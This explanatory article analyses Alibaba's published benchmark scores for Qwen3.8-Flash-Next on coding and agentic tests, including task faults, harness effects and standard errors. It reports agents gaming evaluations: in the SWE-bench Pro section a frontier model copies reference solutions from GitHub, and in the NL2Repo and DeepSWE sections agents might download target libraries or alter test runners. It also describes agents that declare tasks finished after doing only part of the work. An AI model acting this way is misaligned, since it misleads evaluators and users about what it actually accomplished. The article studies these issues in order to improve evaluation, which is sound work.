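# Benchmark results of Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on coding and agentic tasks

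## The two models and the published evaluations

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Flash-Next below) is a large language model from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It takes text, images and video as input and writes text. Alibaba released it on 26 August 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. On the same day, the company announced Qwen3.8-Flash (Flash below), a hosted version that customers pay for by use.

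Alibaba promotes Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next for coding and for work as agents. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs the project's tests and uses the error messages to decide what to change next. Alibaba published scores on 22 benchmarks with the release and classifies 13 of them as coding or agentic.

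### Two names and one set of scores

According to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026), Qwen scheduled the model's download for 11 p.m. Beijing time, along with a copy in the more compact FP8 number format. On the official model card, the page that accompanies the download, Qwen lists the licence as qwen-community-1.0 and describes Flash-Next as an experimental preview of the architecture planned for Qwen4, its next generation. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, a compressed edition of the model, reproduces the card with its score tables. Qwen had done something similar a year earlier. Its release list dates Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which had a hybrid attention design, to September 2025 and the first Qwen3.5 model, also a hybrid, to February 2026.

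The card and Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next* both contain the same sentence describing Flash as the "official version based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next", with extra production features such as built-in tools and a default context length of 1 million tokens. It is unclear from this wording whether Flash has exactly the same parameters or was trained further. Alibaba Cloud had similarly offered Qwen3.5-Plus, with the same two additions, as the hosted counterpart to the open Qwen3.5 model.

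Both score tables in the model card are for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Alibaba Cloud's product page for the hosted model, *qwen3.8-flash*, lists prices, limits and regional features but no benchmark results. Alibaba therefore appears not to have published separate scores for Flash.

Press reports blurred the distinction between the two models. 凤凰网科技 (the technology desk of the news site ifeng), in *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026), credited Flash with leads over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of 9.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, and 22.5 points on AndroidWorld, a test of operating a phone. Those are the gaps in the model card for Flash-Next, which scored 62.5 to Opus's 53.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 84.5 to 62.0 on AndroidWorld. The article's margins on two visual tests, MathVision and ERQA, also match that card to the decimal.

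The same article places the model above Opus 4.6 and close to Opus 4.8. Alibaba's tables include Opus 4.6 at maximum effort but not Opus 4.8, so the card does not support the comparison with Opus 4.8.

The business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) reported in *阿里千问发布Qwen3.8-Flash模型* (2026) that Flash launched at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 3 yuan per million output tokens. By early November, Alibaba Cloud listed 0.8 and 2.7 yuan in Beijing, and 1.094 and 3.427 yuan in Singapore. Input that the service has already processed and cached costs 0.1 yuan per million tokens in Beijing, which matters for agents because they usually resend their whole history to the model at every step. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model needs to complete it.

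### Tokens, parameters and experts

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it and repeats the process. Its parameters are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it computes these probabilities.

Flash-Next is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only a small share of its parameters to compute each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. Each of Flash-Next's 48 layers contains 512 small sub-networks, called experts. A router picks ten of them for each token, and one additional shared expert always runs. The outside paper *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) puts the routed experts at 120.8 billion of the main model's 125 billion parameters. Ten of 512 experts is about 2%, so each token uses roughly 2.4 billion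 of the routed experts' parameters. The shared expert and the other parts that handle every token account for the rest of the 6 billion parameters active for each token.

The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes, while the total number determines how much memory the model occupies. Flash-Next has 6 billion active parameters, but its total is a good deal larger.

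Another 51 billion parameters are in a separate table of n-gram embeddings. An n-gram here is a run of two or three tokens. The model looks up stored numbers for the run it has just processed, which gives it extra information about common phrases and local patterns. LMSYS (2026), the group behind the serving software SGLang, notes that these lookups need very little extra computation. The table can stay in ordinary computer memory instead of on the AI chip. Published model sizes differ partly because only some include the table. Qwen's headline figure of 125 billion excludes it, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks the model's speed, includes it and counts 176 billion. Neither figure includes a 4-billion-parameter module that predicts several tokens ahead to speed up text generation.

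The context window is the number of tokens a model can process at once. An agent fills it quickly with file contents, tool results and the model's own reasoning. Flash-Next has a native window of 262,144 tokens, usually written 256K, and uses sparse attention to limit the computation that long inputs require. Users can extend the window to 1 million tokens with YaRN, which rescales how the model represents positions in the text. Qwen warns in the model card that the common open-source implementations apply the same scaling regardless of input length, which can hurt performance on shorter texts.

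Flash has the 1-million-token window by default and accepts up to 991,808 tokens of input. 第一财经 reports that it has the same native window and YaRN extension as Flash-Next. If Alibaba serves Flash with fixed scaling, its results on tasks of ordinary length could differ somewhat from the scores in the card. Flash also differs in its built-in tools, which vary by region. Alibaba Cloud offers web search with Flash in Beijing and Singapore but not in Frankfurt, Tokyo, Virginia or Hong Kong.

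### Where the evidence comes from

Developers train models like Flash-Next in two broad stages. Pretraining on a very large body of data produces the base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to behave as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason before answering and use tools. Alibaba tested Flash-Next after each stage and published the two sets of results in different documents.

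The Qwen Team's technical report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), gives the base model's results on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and languages. Most of these benchmarks put a few worked examples in the prompt before the question. Three test coding. One of the three, SWEBench-Pretrain, is a variant for models that have only been through pretraining, and is easy to confuse with the agentic SWE-bench Pro. In the introduction, the team also announces an evaluation of the post-trained model, but the evaluation section has no scores for it. The report is therefore good evidence about the architecture but only weak evidence of how the finished model performs as an agent.

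The model card is the main source for the finished model. Alibaba ran all the tests behind the card's Flash-Next scores and published the results itself. It also designed two of the 13 coding and agentic tests, CoWorkBench for office work and RecreationBench for rebuilding applications, so high scores on these two could partly reflect their similarity to the company's own training tasks.

Outside evaluations provide a check on Alibaba's figures, but they don't all test the same model. Evaluators who call Alibaba's service under the name qwen3.8-flash test Flash, while those who download the weights test Flash-Next, often in compressed form. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, for instance, used a community version that stores the routed experts at 4 bits per parameter and takes up about 115 GiB. Such compression can change a model's answers, so a lower score from a compressed copy would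 not by itself contradict Alibaba's figure.

### The models in Alibaba's comparison

Alibaba set Flash-Next beside four other models.

| Model | Maker | Total parameters | Active parameters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Next | Alibaba | 125B, plus 51B in n-gram embeddings | 6B | 26 August 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27B | 27B | 14 August 2026 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Alibaba | 397B | 17B | 2026, between Qwen3.6 (April) and Qwen3.8 (August) |
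| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek | 284B | 13B | 31 July 2026, going by its name |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | not given | not given | February 2026 |

Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model released twelve days before Flash-Next. It needs far less memory than Flash-Next but uses more than four times as many parameters per token. Qwen3.7-Plus is the larger predecessor whose quality the Qwen Team aimed to retain at a fraction of the training cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, from another Chinese developer, is the only competing mixture-of-experts model whose size Alibaba lists. It appears in the table of language tests but not in the table of visual tests.

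The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, the best-known model in the set, needs the most care. By August, Anthropic had already released a newer model, Opus 4.7, whose system card Qwen cites in the card for Qwen3.8-27B. Opus 4.6 has scores on only seven of the 13 coding and agentic tests. On SWE-bench Pro, the source of the 9.1-point lead, Alibaba used the officially published Opus score but ran the other models itself, after correcting tasks it considered faulty. The lead is therefore probably based on results from two slightly different versions of the test.

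### How Alibaba ran the tests

A model cannot open files or run commands by itself, so agentic tests use a harness, a program that gives the model tools and instructions, carries out the actions it requests, and returns the results for its next step. Alibaba's coding tests use two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. A model can score higher in one than in the other, so an agentic score measures the model and harness together.

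Many agentic tests report pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. A few use pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. A model with an independent 40% chance of solving each task on each attempt would score 40% at pass@1 and $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78%, at pass@3.

Chance enters because the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. Two settings control the draw. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then its probability at temperature $T$ is

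$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, while a temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The top_p setting then excludes the least likely tokens. At 0.95, the model draws only from the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%.

Alibaba used a temperature of 1.0, a top_p of 0.95 and a 256K context window on three coding tests: DeepSWE 1.1, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. It does not give these settings for the other tests, but it recommends the same temperature and top_p to users whenever the model reasons before answering, so it may well have used them in those tests too.

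The card also omits the reasoning effort used for the published scores. This setting controls how much the model writes in its reasoning before it answers or acts. Flash-Next has three levels, low, medium and xhigh, with xhigh as the default. The scores most likely come from the default, but Alibaba does not confirm this, and lower levels may not give the same results. According to Qwen's guidance in Interfaze's copy of the card, less reasoning can make an agent fail and retry more often, and so use more time and tokens overall.

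Alibaba gives no margins of error. As a rough guide, a model that solves 60% of 500 tasks, with one attempt at each, has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 500}$, or about 2.2 percentage points. Alibaba's scores for Qwen3.7-Plus changed by similar amounts between two model cards published twelve days apart. Its SWE-bench Pro score was 57.6 in the card for Qwen3.8-27B and 55.8 in the later card for Flash-Next, with the same harness and settings. Its DeepSWE 1.1 score rose from 14.2 to 16.5, possibly because Alibaba used only Claude Code for the first figure and reported the better result from two harnesses for the second. Flash-Next's lead over Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Pro, 62.5 to 61.7, is smaller than either change.

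## Coding: repairing, extending and building software

Alibaba lists four coding tests in the model card's language table. In three of them the model changes existing software, and in the fourth it builds a Python library from a written specification. LiveCodeBench v6, a set of short competition problems, appears in the same table under general abilities, so it is not one of the 13 coding and agentic tests.

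Unsloth's copy of the card gives the following scores, all in per cent. A dash means that Alibaba reported no score.

| Test | Tasks | Harness | Flash-Next | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 113 | better of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent | 58.7 | 54.4 | 42.2 | 16.5 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 before Alibaba's corrections | Claude Code | 62.5 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 53.4 (published score) |
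| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | mini-SWE-agent | 81.0 | – | 73.8 | 75.8 | 77.5 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | Claude Code | 48.1 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 1,055 in the full release | not given | 91.9 | 90.6 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 88.8 |

Flash-Next has the highest score on four of the five tests, but by narrow margins. It leads the second-best model by 4.3 points on DeepSWE, 3.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, 1.3 on LiveCodeBench and 0.8 on SWE-bench Pro. On NL2Repo-Bench, it trails DeepSeek's model by 6.1 points.

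### One SWE-bench Pro task from issue to grade

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built SWE-bench Pro from the version histories of real software projects (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Each task comes from two consecutive saved versions of a project, where the later one fixed a bug or added a feature. The task starts from the earlier version. The tests that the project's developers added or changed are used for grading, and the rest of the change is the reference solution. On average, a reference solution changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files.

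The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks from 11 repositories, in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Scale AI keeps another 858 tasks private and has 276 more from startups' proprietary code. Alibaba does not say which part it used, but it could only have corrected tasks it had access to, so its scores are almost certainly for the public part.

One task is to add Google Books as a fallback source of book details for Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to have a web page for every book. Open Library's BookWorm component fills in missing details about books that users import, relying on Amazon and the ISBNdb database. Books with only a 13-digit ISBN often end up with incomplete records.

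The agent starts with the old version of the code in a container, an isolated environment with all the necessary software installed. It also receives three pieces of text:

- The problem statement explains why Open Library needs the new source and what a successful change would achieve.
- The requirements fix the details. The code may turn to Google Books only for a 13-digit ISBN for which Amazon returned nothing, and only if the request has two particular options switched on. If Google Books returns more than one match, the code must log a warning and skip the book.
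- The interface lists the functions that the agent has to create. For example, `fetch_google_book` must take an ISBN and return the raw response from Google, or `None` if the request fails.

Alibaba ran the agent in Claude Code. A sensible agent would first read `scripts/affiliate_server.py` to see how the Amazon lookup works. It would then add the new functions to that file, register `google_books` as a valid source in a second file, and adjust the import code in two others. It can run the project's existing tests but has no access to the tests used to grade it.

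Once the agent has finished, the grader adds the hidden tests to the project and runs two groups. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass on the new code. According to the problem statement, tests for this task should confirm that the code reads the title, authors and other fields correctly, handles missing fields, and returns nothing when Google Books finds no match or several. The pass-to-pass tests already passed before the change and show whether the agent has broken anything. The task counts as solved only if both groups pass. An agent that handled everything except multiple matches would get no credit if a hidden test covered that case.

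The interface matters because the hidden tests call functions by name, so good code under a different name would fail. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the interface from the prompt, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%.

### Faulty tasks and Alibaba's corrections

The same dependence on tests from past projects has caused many of the benchmark's problems. Developers wrote those tests to check a particular change and had no reason to allow for other ways of making it.

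OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro after giving up on an older test, SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

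Some of the faults lower scores. A hidden test may require a detail that the prompt never mentioned, or the prompt may be misleading. Other faults raise scores, because the tests cover too little of the requested feature and incomplete solutions pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random tasks published on the forum LessWrong, found examples of both. One task for the forum software NodeBB was to let people register with an invitation but no email address, yet both tests supplied one. In a task for flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the hidden tests reproduced an old bug. The operator "is not one of" had to return false when the value was 3 and the list did not contain 3, so a correct solution would fail.

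*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extensive repair so far, which fixed 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. This affected about two thirds of the original tasks, but not all of those had necessarily given wrong results, since 223 of the repairs changed only grading files, for instance so that the grader ran fewer irrelevant tests. However, 141 tasks had tests that depended on something the instructions left out. In one, two agents named an application `Sample.app`, as the instructions implied, and failed because the test accepted only `Sample`.

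The eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the repaired tasks. Flash-Next's 62.5% is not comparable with these scores because it comes from a version of the tasks that Alibaba had corrected itself. Dan and colleagues released their version in October 2026, two months after Flash-Next came out. Alibaba has not published how many tasks it changed, what it changed in them or whether it dropped any, so nobody outside the company can tell how much easier its version is than the original.

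This matters most for Claude Opus 4.6, whose published score of 53.4 probably comes from the original tasks. If faulty tests had made Opus fail 15% of those tasks whatever it wrote, its score without them would have been 53.4 / 0.85, or about 62.8, slightly above Flash-Next's. The 15% is only an illustration, and corrections to lenient tests would lower the score. Still, correcting the tasks could account for a large part of Flash-Next's 9.1-point lead, which makes this comparison the least reliable in the row. The comparisons with Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek's model are much more reliable, because all of those scores come from the same version of the test and the same harness.

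Agents can also find the answers online, because the tasks come from public projects whose developers have already published the fixes. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The evaluator Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Alibaba describes a block on such copying for NL2Repo-Bench but mentions none for SWE-bench Pro. There is no evidence that Flash-Next copied solutions, but the published settings do not rule it out.

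### What a lead of 0.8 points is worth

Even a flawless benchmark contains only a limited number of tasks, and a different selection of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. For a model that solves a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, with one attempt at each, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard bases its margins of error on the same binomial statistics. If Alibaba's corrected version still has 731 tasks, the standard error of Flash-Next's score is

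$$\sqrt{\frac{0.625 \times 0.375}{731}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, from 59.0% to 66.0%. With 642 tasks, the number that survived the later repair by Dan and colleagues, the standard error would be 1.9 points, so the missing task count makes little difference here.

Qwen3.8-27B's 61.7% has a standard error of 1.8 points as well. For the difference between two independent scores, the standard errors combine as

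$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

Flash-Next's lead of 0.8 points, about six tasks out of 731, is only a third of that, so the two Qwen models are level on this test. The calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty, because both models worked on the same tasks and probably failed many of the same ones. The standard error therefore depends on how often one model solved a task that the other did not. If that happened on just 10% of the tasks, the standard error of the difference would shrink to about 1.2 points, which is still larger than the lead.

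The 6.5-point lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, so the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain it.

### DeepSWE 1.1

Datacurve designed DeepSWE to avoid several problems with SWE-bench Pro. It wrote the tasks itself and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no published fix for an agent to find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories. The tasks cover TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. The agent works without internet access.

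Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) task list includes parsing multipart responses in httpx, a Python web library, and checkpoints for safe data imports in sqlite-utils, a database tool. The prompts are shorter and less detailed than those in SWE-bench Pro, as *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* notes, so the agent has to work out more of the design itself.

The dataset page for version 1.1, Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, explains the grading. When the agent has finished, it commits its work, saving the changes in the project's version history. The grading software extracts these changes as a patch and applies them to a fresh copy of the project in a separate container, so anything else the agent altered in its own environment, such as the program that runs the tests, has no effect on the grade. Hand-written tests then check how the software behaves. Any solution that behaves correctly passes, whatever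 names or structure it uses.

The training data of models trained in the summer of 2026 may still contain the tasks, since Datacurve's list dates from 30 May and the task folders include the reference solutions.

Flash-Next scored 58.7% on DeepSWE, 16.5 points more than Qwen3.8-27B. With only 113 tasks, the uncertainty is much larger than on SWE-bench Pro:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.587 \times 0.413}{113}} \approx 0.046.$$

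Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Flash-Next's lead is 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, which is 6.6 points. If the two models were equally good, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times, so Flash-Next is very probably better at this kind of work. The size of its advantage is less certain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 29 points.

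These figures assume one attempt per task, and Alibaba probably made more. No whole number of solved tasks out of 113 gives 58.7%, since 66 would give 58.4% and 67 would give 59.3%. The scores of both Flash-Next and Qwen3.8-27B would fit an average over three runs. Repeated runs reduce the randomness in the model's output but not the uncertainty from having only 113 tasks. The real standard errors may therefore be smaller than those above, which would strengthen the case for a real difference from Qwen3.8-27B. But the 4.3-point lead over DeepSeek's model is smaller than its 6.6-point standard error, which more runs could reduce to 3.8 points at best.

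Alibaba tested the models in two harnesses and reported the higher score, which tends to inflate every model's result. If a model were equally good in both harnesses and the errors of the two measurements were independent, picking the higher score would add $\text{SE}/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, here about 2.6 points. The actual effect is probably smaller because both harnesses were tested on the same tasks. Flash-Next did best in mini-SWE-agent, which Epoch AI lists as the harness for all current entries on DeepSWE's public leaderboard. Its success rate on such tasks is probably lower in Claude Code, but Alibaba has not published that figure.

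Qwen3.7-Plus scores 16.5% on DeepSWE. Flash-Next beats it by 42.2 points on this test but by only 5 to 7 points on the other three coding tests. Changes in training are a likelier explanation for most of the gain than the new architecture, since Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model without that architecture, also beats Qwen3.7-Plus by 25.7 points. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* reports an even larger gain for DeepSeek's larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which went from 12.8% to 62.7% on DeepSWE between its April preview and its August version with the same architecture and parameter count. Both companies may have trained their models specifically for long coding tasks of this type.

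### How much a harness can change a score

The same article on DeepSeek-V4-Pro contains a good example of how far a score can depend on the harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multistep tasks in a command-line environment, three organisations measured DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813:

| Measured by | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | its own internal harness | 54.68% |
| Artificial Analysis | Terminus 2 | 78.7% |
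| DeepSeek | minimal mode of DeepSeek Harness | 87.9% |

The two outside measurements are 24 points apart, and DeepSeek's own is 9 points above the higher of them. The harness may not explain the whole gap, because time limits, reasoning effort and other settings may also have differed. Differences this large are why scores from different evaluators cannot simply be put side by side in a table.

A harness affects the result because it determines which tools the model has, how much of a long file or error message the model receives, and what happens when a command fails. Mini-SWE-agent offers little more than a command line. Claude Code has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, along with long instructions on how to use them. A model trained with similar tools will make fewer mistakes with them.

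The effect is often much smaller than in the Terminal-Bench case. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on Agents' Last Exam, a test of demanding professional tasks, in which pass rates moved by between 4.9 and 7.2 points when a different competitive harness ran the same tasks. The range from the weakest model to the strongest was roughly three times as wide. Dan and colleagues found that the choice of harness changed the cost more than the accuracy for open-weight models on their version of SWE-bench Pro.

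Alibaba used one harness for all the models it ran on SWE-bench Pro, and names one harness for SWE-bench Multilingual and one for NL2Repo-Bench. Using the same harness removes the most obvious source of distortion within each row. But a harness may still suit some models better than others, and a company can choose the one in which its own model looks best. A lead of 4 or 5 points could disappear in a different harness.

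### SWE-bench Multilingual

The original SWE-bench used 12 repositories, all in Python. SWE-bench Multilingual extends the method to other languages. According to SWE-bench's *Multilingual leaderboard*, it has 300 tasks from 42 repositories, all drawn from real pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a project. Go, Java, PHP, Ruby and Rust each account for 42 to 44 tasks, as do JavaScript and TypeScript combined. Another 30 tasks are in C and 12 are in C++.

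As in the original, the agent receives an issue and the project's code, and the grader runs the tests from the real fix. This format does not include the human-written requirements and interfaces that Scale AI added for SWE-bench Pro.

Flash-Next's 81.0% is the best score in the row, with a standard error of about 2.3 points if Alibaba made one attempt per task. Its 7.2-point lead over Qwen3.8-27B is roughly twice the standard error of the difference, so the gap is probably real. Its 3.5-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. Alibaba gives no results by language, and C++ makes up 4% of the tasks, so a developer who works mainly in C++ can learn very little from the overall score.

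Qwen3.7-Plus does surprisingly well on SWE-bench Multilingual, scoring 2.0 points higher than Qwen3.8-27B, although it trails that model by 25.7 points on DeepSWE. One possible reason is that the tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual are shorter and closer to what earlier models were trained on. Another is that the fixes are public, and a model with 397 billion parameters may have memorized more of them. Alibaba's figures are compatible with both explanations, and the 2-point difference is within the margin of error.

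### Building a library from a specification

In NL2Repo-Bench, the agent starts with an empty folder and a single document that describes an existing Python library in enough detail to rewrite it from scratch. The document averages about 18,800 tokens and covers the library's purpose, the packages it depends on and the behaviour of each function that the tests will call, with examples for some functions. The agent has to plan the structure, write all the files and make the result installable, without seeing the original code or its tests.

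*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) describes how a team led from ByteDance and several universities built the 104 tasks from libraries of 300 to 120,000 lines that had working test suites. An automatic scanner listed every function and class in each library, and annotators used the list to write the specification. The team then ran coding agents on the draft specifications, and a senior engineer checked whether the agent or gaps in the specification caused the failures.

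The benchmark software runs each original library's tests on the agent's version and averages the pass rates across libraries. An agent that passed 90% of the tests for one library and 10% for another would score 50%, even though neither library worked completely. Flash-Next's 48.1% therefore does not mean that it rebuilt nearly half of the libraries. In the 2025 paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.9% in the OpenHands harness but passed the complete test suite for only three of the 104 libraries. Alibaba has not published how many complete test suites Flash-Next passed.

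Small structural mistakes can greatly lower a model's score in this test. If one file that Python needs to recognise a package is missing, the tests cannot import the code and many of them fail, however good the rest is. Stopping too early was another common problem in the 2025 experiments. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an earlier Qwen model, scored 13.8%. It reported that it was finished within 100 rounds on 49.0% of the tasks and never properly finished another 46.2%. A model that stopped early that often could hardly reach 48.1%, so Flash-Next must do so considerably less often.

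The agent could also cheat by downloading the library it is supposed to write. The original benchmark setup did not restrict the tools available in the environment, but Alibaba blocked commands that tried to reach the target repository, such as `pip install`, `pip download` and `git clone`. This makes its scores more credible, although a list of forbidden commands may not catch every way of fetching a file, and a model could still remember parts of the library from training. The scores are also not directly comparable with results from evaluators who left access open.

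DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 leads the row with 54.2%. Tasks in this test can score anywhere between 0 and 1, so the standard error formula gives only an upper limit. For the 6.1-point difference between DeepSeek's model and Flash-Next, that limit is 6.9 points. The actual standard error is probably well below that, since most libraries will have received partial credit. The lead may be real, but confirming it would require the scores for individual libraries. The half-point difference between Flash-Next and Claude Opus 4.6 is negligible.

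The choice of harness is less of a concern here than elsewhere. In the 2025 paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.2% in Claude Code, 39.9% in OpenHands and 39.2% in Cursor. These results are for only one model, and the scores of Flash-Next and DeepSeek's model might vary more between harnesses.

### LiveCodeBench v6

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests. The model reads a problem description and writes a complete, usually short program. The grader then runs it on hidden inputs and compares its output with the correct answers. There is no existing code to understand, and in the standard version of the test the model has no tools, so it cannot run its program before answering.

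The sixth release contains 1,055 problems from contests held between May 2023 and April 2025. Developers often report results only for problems from the most recent months, to reduce the chance that a model was trained on them. Alibaba does not specify which problems it used. All five models in its table date from 2026, so the solutions to any of these problems could have been in their training data.

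The five scores lie between 88.8% and 91.9%, too close together to show much about which model programs better. Qwen3.7-Plus is only 2.3 points behind Flash-Next on these contest problems, yet it solved fewer than a third as many of the DeepSWE tasks. Skill at writing short, self-contained programs seems to be a poor predictor of how well a model makes long changes to a large project.

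## Tool use and office work

The other four agentic tests in Alibaba's language table have the model operate business software, write reports from a folder of source files, or produce professional work such as financial workbooks and machining programs. Unsloth's copy of the card gives these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Tasks | Flash-Next | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus | Claude Opus 4.6 |
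|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon Verified, pass@1 | 108 | 73.5 | 70.3 | 67.1 | 50.6 | – |
| JobBench | 65 in the main set | 55.7 | 41.3 | 33.4 | 27.6 | 36.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam, pass@1 | 150 public | 24.3 | 25.2 | 20.4 | 13.2 | – |
| Agents' Last Exam, partial score | 150 public | 51.2 | – | 42.9 | 33.6 | – |
| CoWorkBench | not given | 73.9 | 45.1 | 70.7 | 65.1 | 68.2 |

Flash-Next has the best score in every row except pass@1 on Agents' Last Exam. Alibaba names the harness for each of its coding tests but not for these four tests, so the settings used for these scores are less certain.

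### Toolathlon Verified

Toolathlon tests whether an agent can carry out a job that involves several applications. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) describes 108 tasks in 32 applications, including Google Calendar, the note-taking service Notion and the online-shop software WooCommerce. The applications have 604 tools in total, most of which agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software. For each task, the agent gets all the tools of the applications it needs and no others, which leaves it between 28 and 128 to choose from.

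Two thirds of the tasks start with realistic data already in the software, such as a course with dozens of students. The instructions are short, and the agent has to find the missing details itself. In one task, it must enter security audit results in a sheet called Week3. The instructions don't specify a format, so it has to copy the one used in the sheets for the first two weeks. When the agent finishes, a script written for that task checks the resulting files, records and accounts.

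Another task involves ten saved versions, or checkpoints, of a machine-learning model. The agent has to find the most accurate one, upload it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face and fill in its README file with results on 15 benchmarks. Li and colleagues published a run by Claude Sonnet 4 on the original version of the task:

1. The agent listed the files. It found the README, the checkpoints, some evaluation code, a folder of figures and an access token for Hugging Face.
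2. It searched for saved results and found none. The README had only placeholders where the scores belonged.
3. It read the evaluation program and concluded that it would have to test each checkpoint itself.
4. It ran the program on the first checkpoint. Three of the 15 benchmarks returned errors, because the designers had put easily fixable syntax mistakes in the test code.
5. It tested the other checkpoints, identified the correct one and uploaded it.

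The run failed after 47 tool calls because the agent had not uploaded the images that the README used from the figures folder. The instructions didn't mention these images, but the agent could have seen from the README that they were needed. The agent chose the right checkpoint but got no credit for it, because a task counts only if the whole result is correct.

Other agents failed by stopping too early. One had to build a spreadsheet with a sheet for each year of the 1940s. It completed 1940, explained that the same steps would work for the other nine years, and declared the task finished. Another entered only 91 of the 116 required records in a Notion database.

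Flash-Next scored 73.5% on Toolathlon Verified, or about 79 of the 108 tasks. The best model in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 38.6% on the original tasks. According to Anthropic, which ran the newer version on Claude Opus 5, Toolathlon Verified is the final release from June 2026, for which people reviewed the prompts, the correct answers and the grading scripts. Repaired tasks may therefore account for part of the rise since 2025.

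Alibaba reports only pass@1, which doesn't show how consistently Flash-Next solves the same task. Anthropic ran each task three times and also counted the tasks that a model solved every time. For its four models, this stricter score was 6 to 9 points lower than pass@1. Claude Opus 5, for example, had a pass@1 of 80.6% but solved only 73.1% of the tasks in all three runs. If Flash-Next's score dropped by a similar amount, it would solve about 65% of the tasks every time.

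The benchmark's software can also lower a score. Anthropic found that the public leaderboard counted runs with no record of any agent actions as failures, including 8 of 324 runs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 11 of 324 for Claude Opus 4.8. Leaving these runs out would raise Sonnet's score from 71.6% to about 73.4% and Opus's from 76.2% to about 78.9%. Flash-Next leads DeepSeek's model by 3.2 points, so a few runs like these on one side could account for most of the gap.

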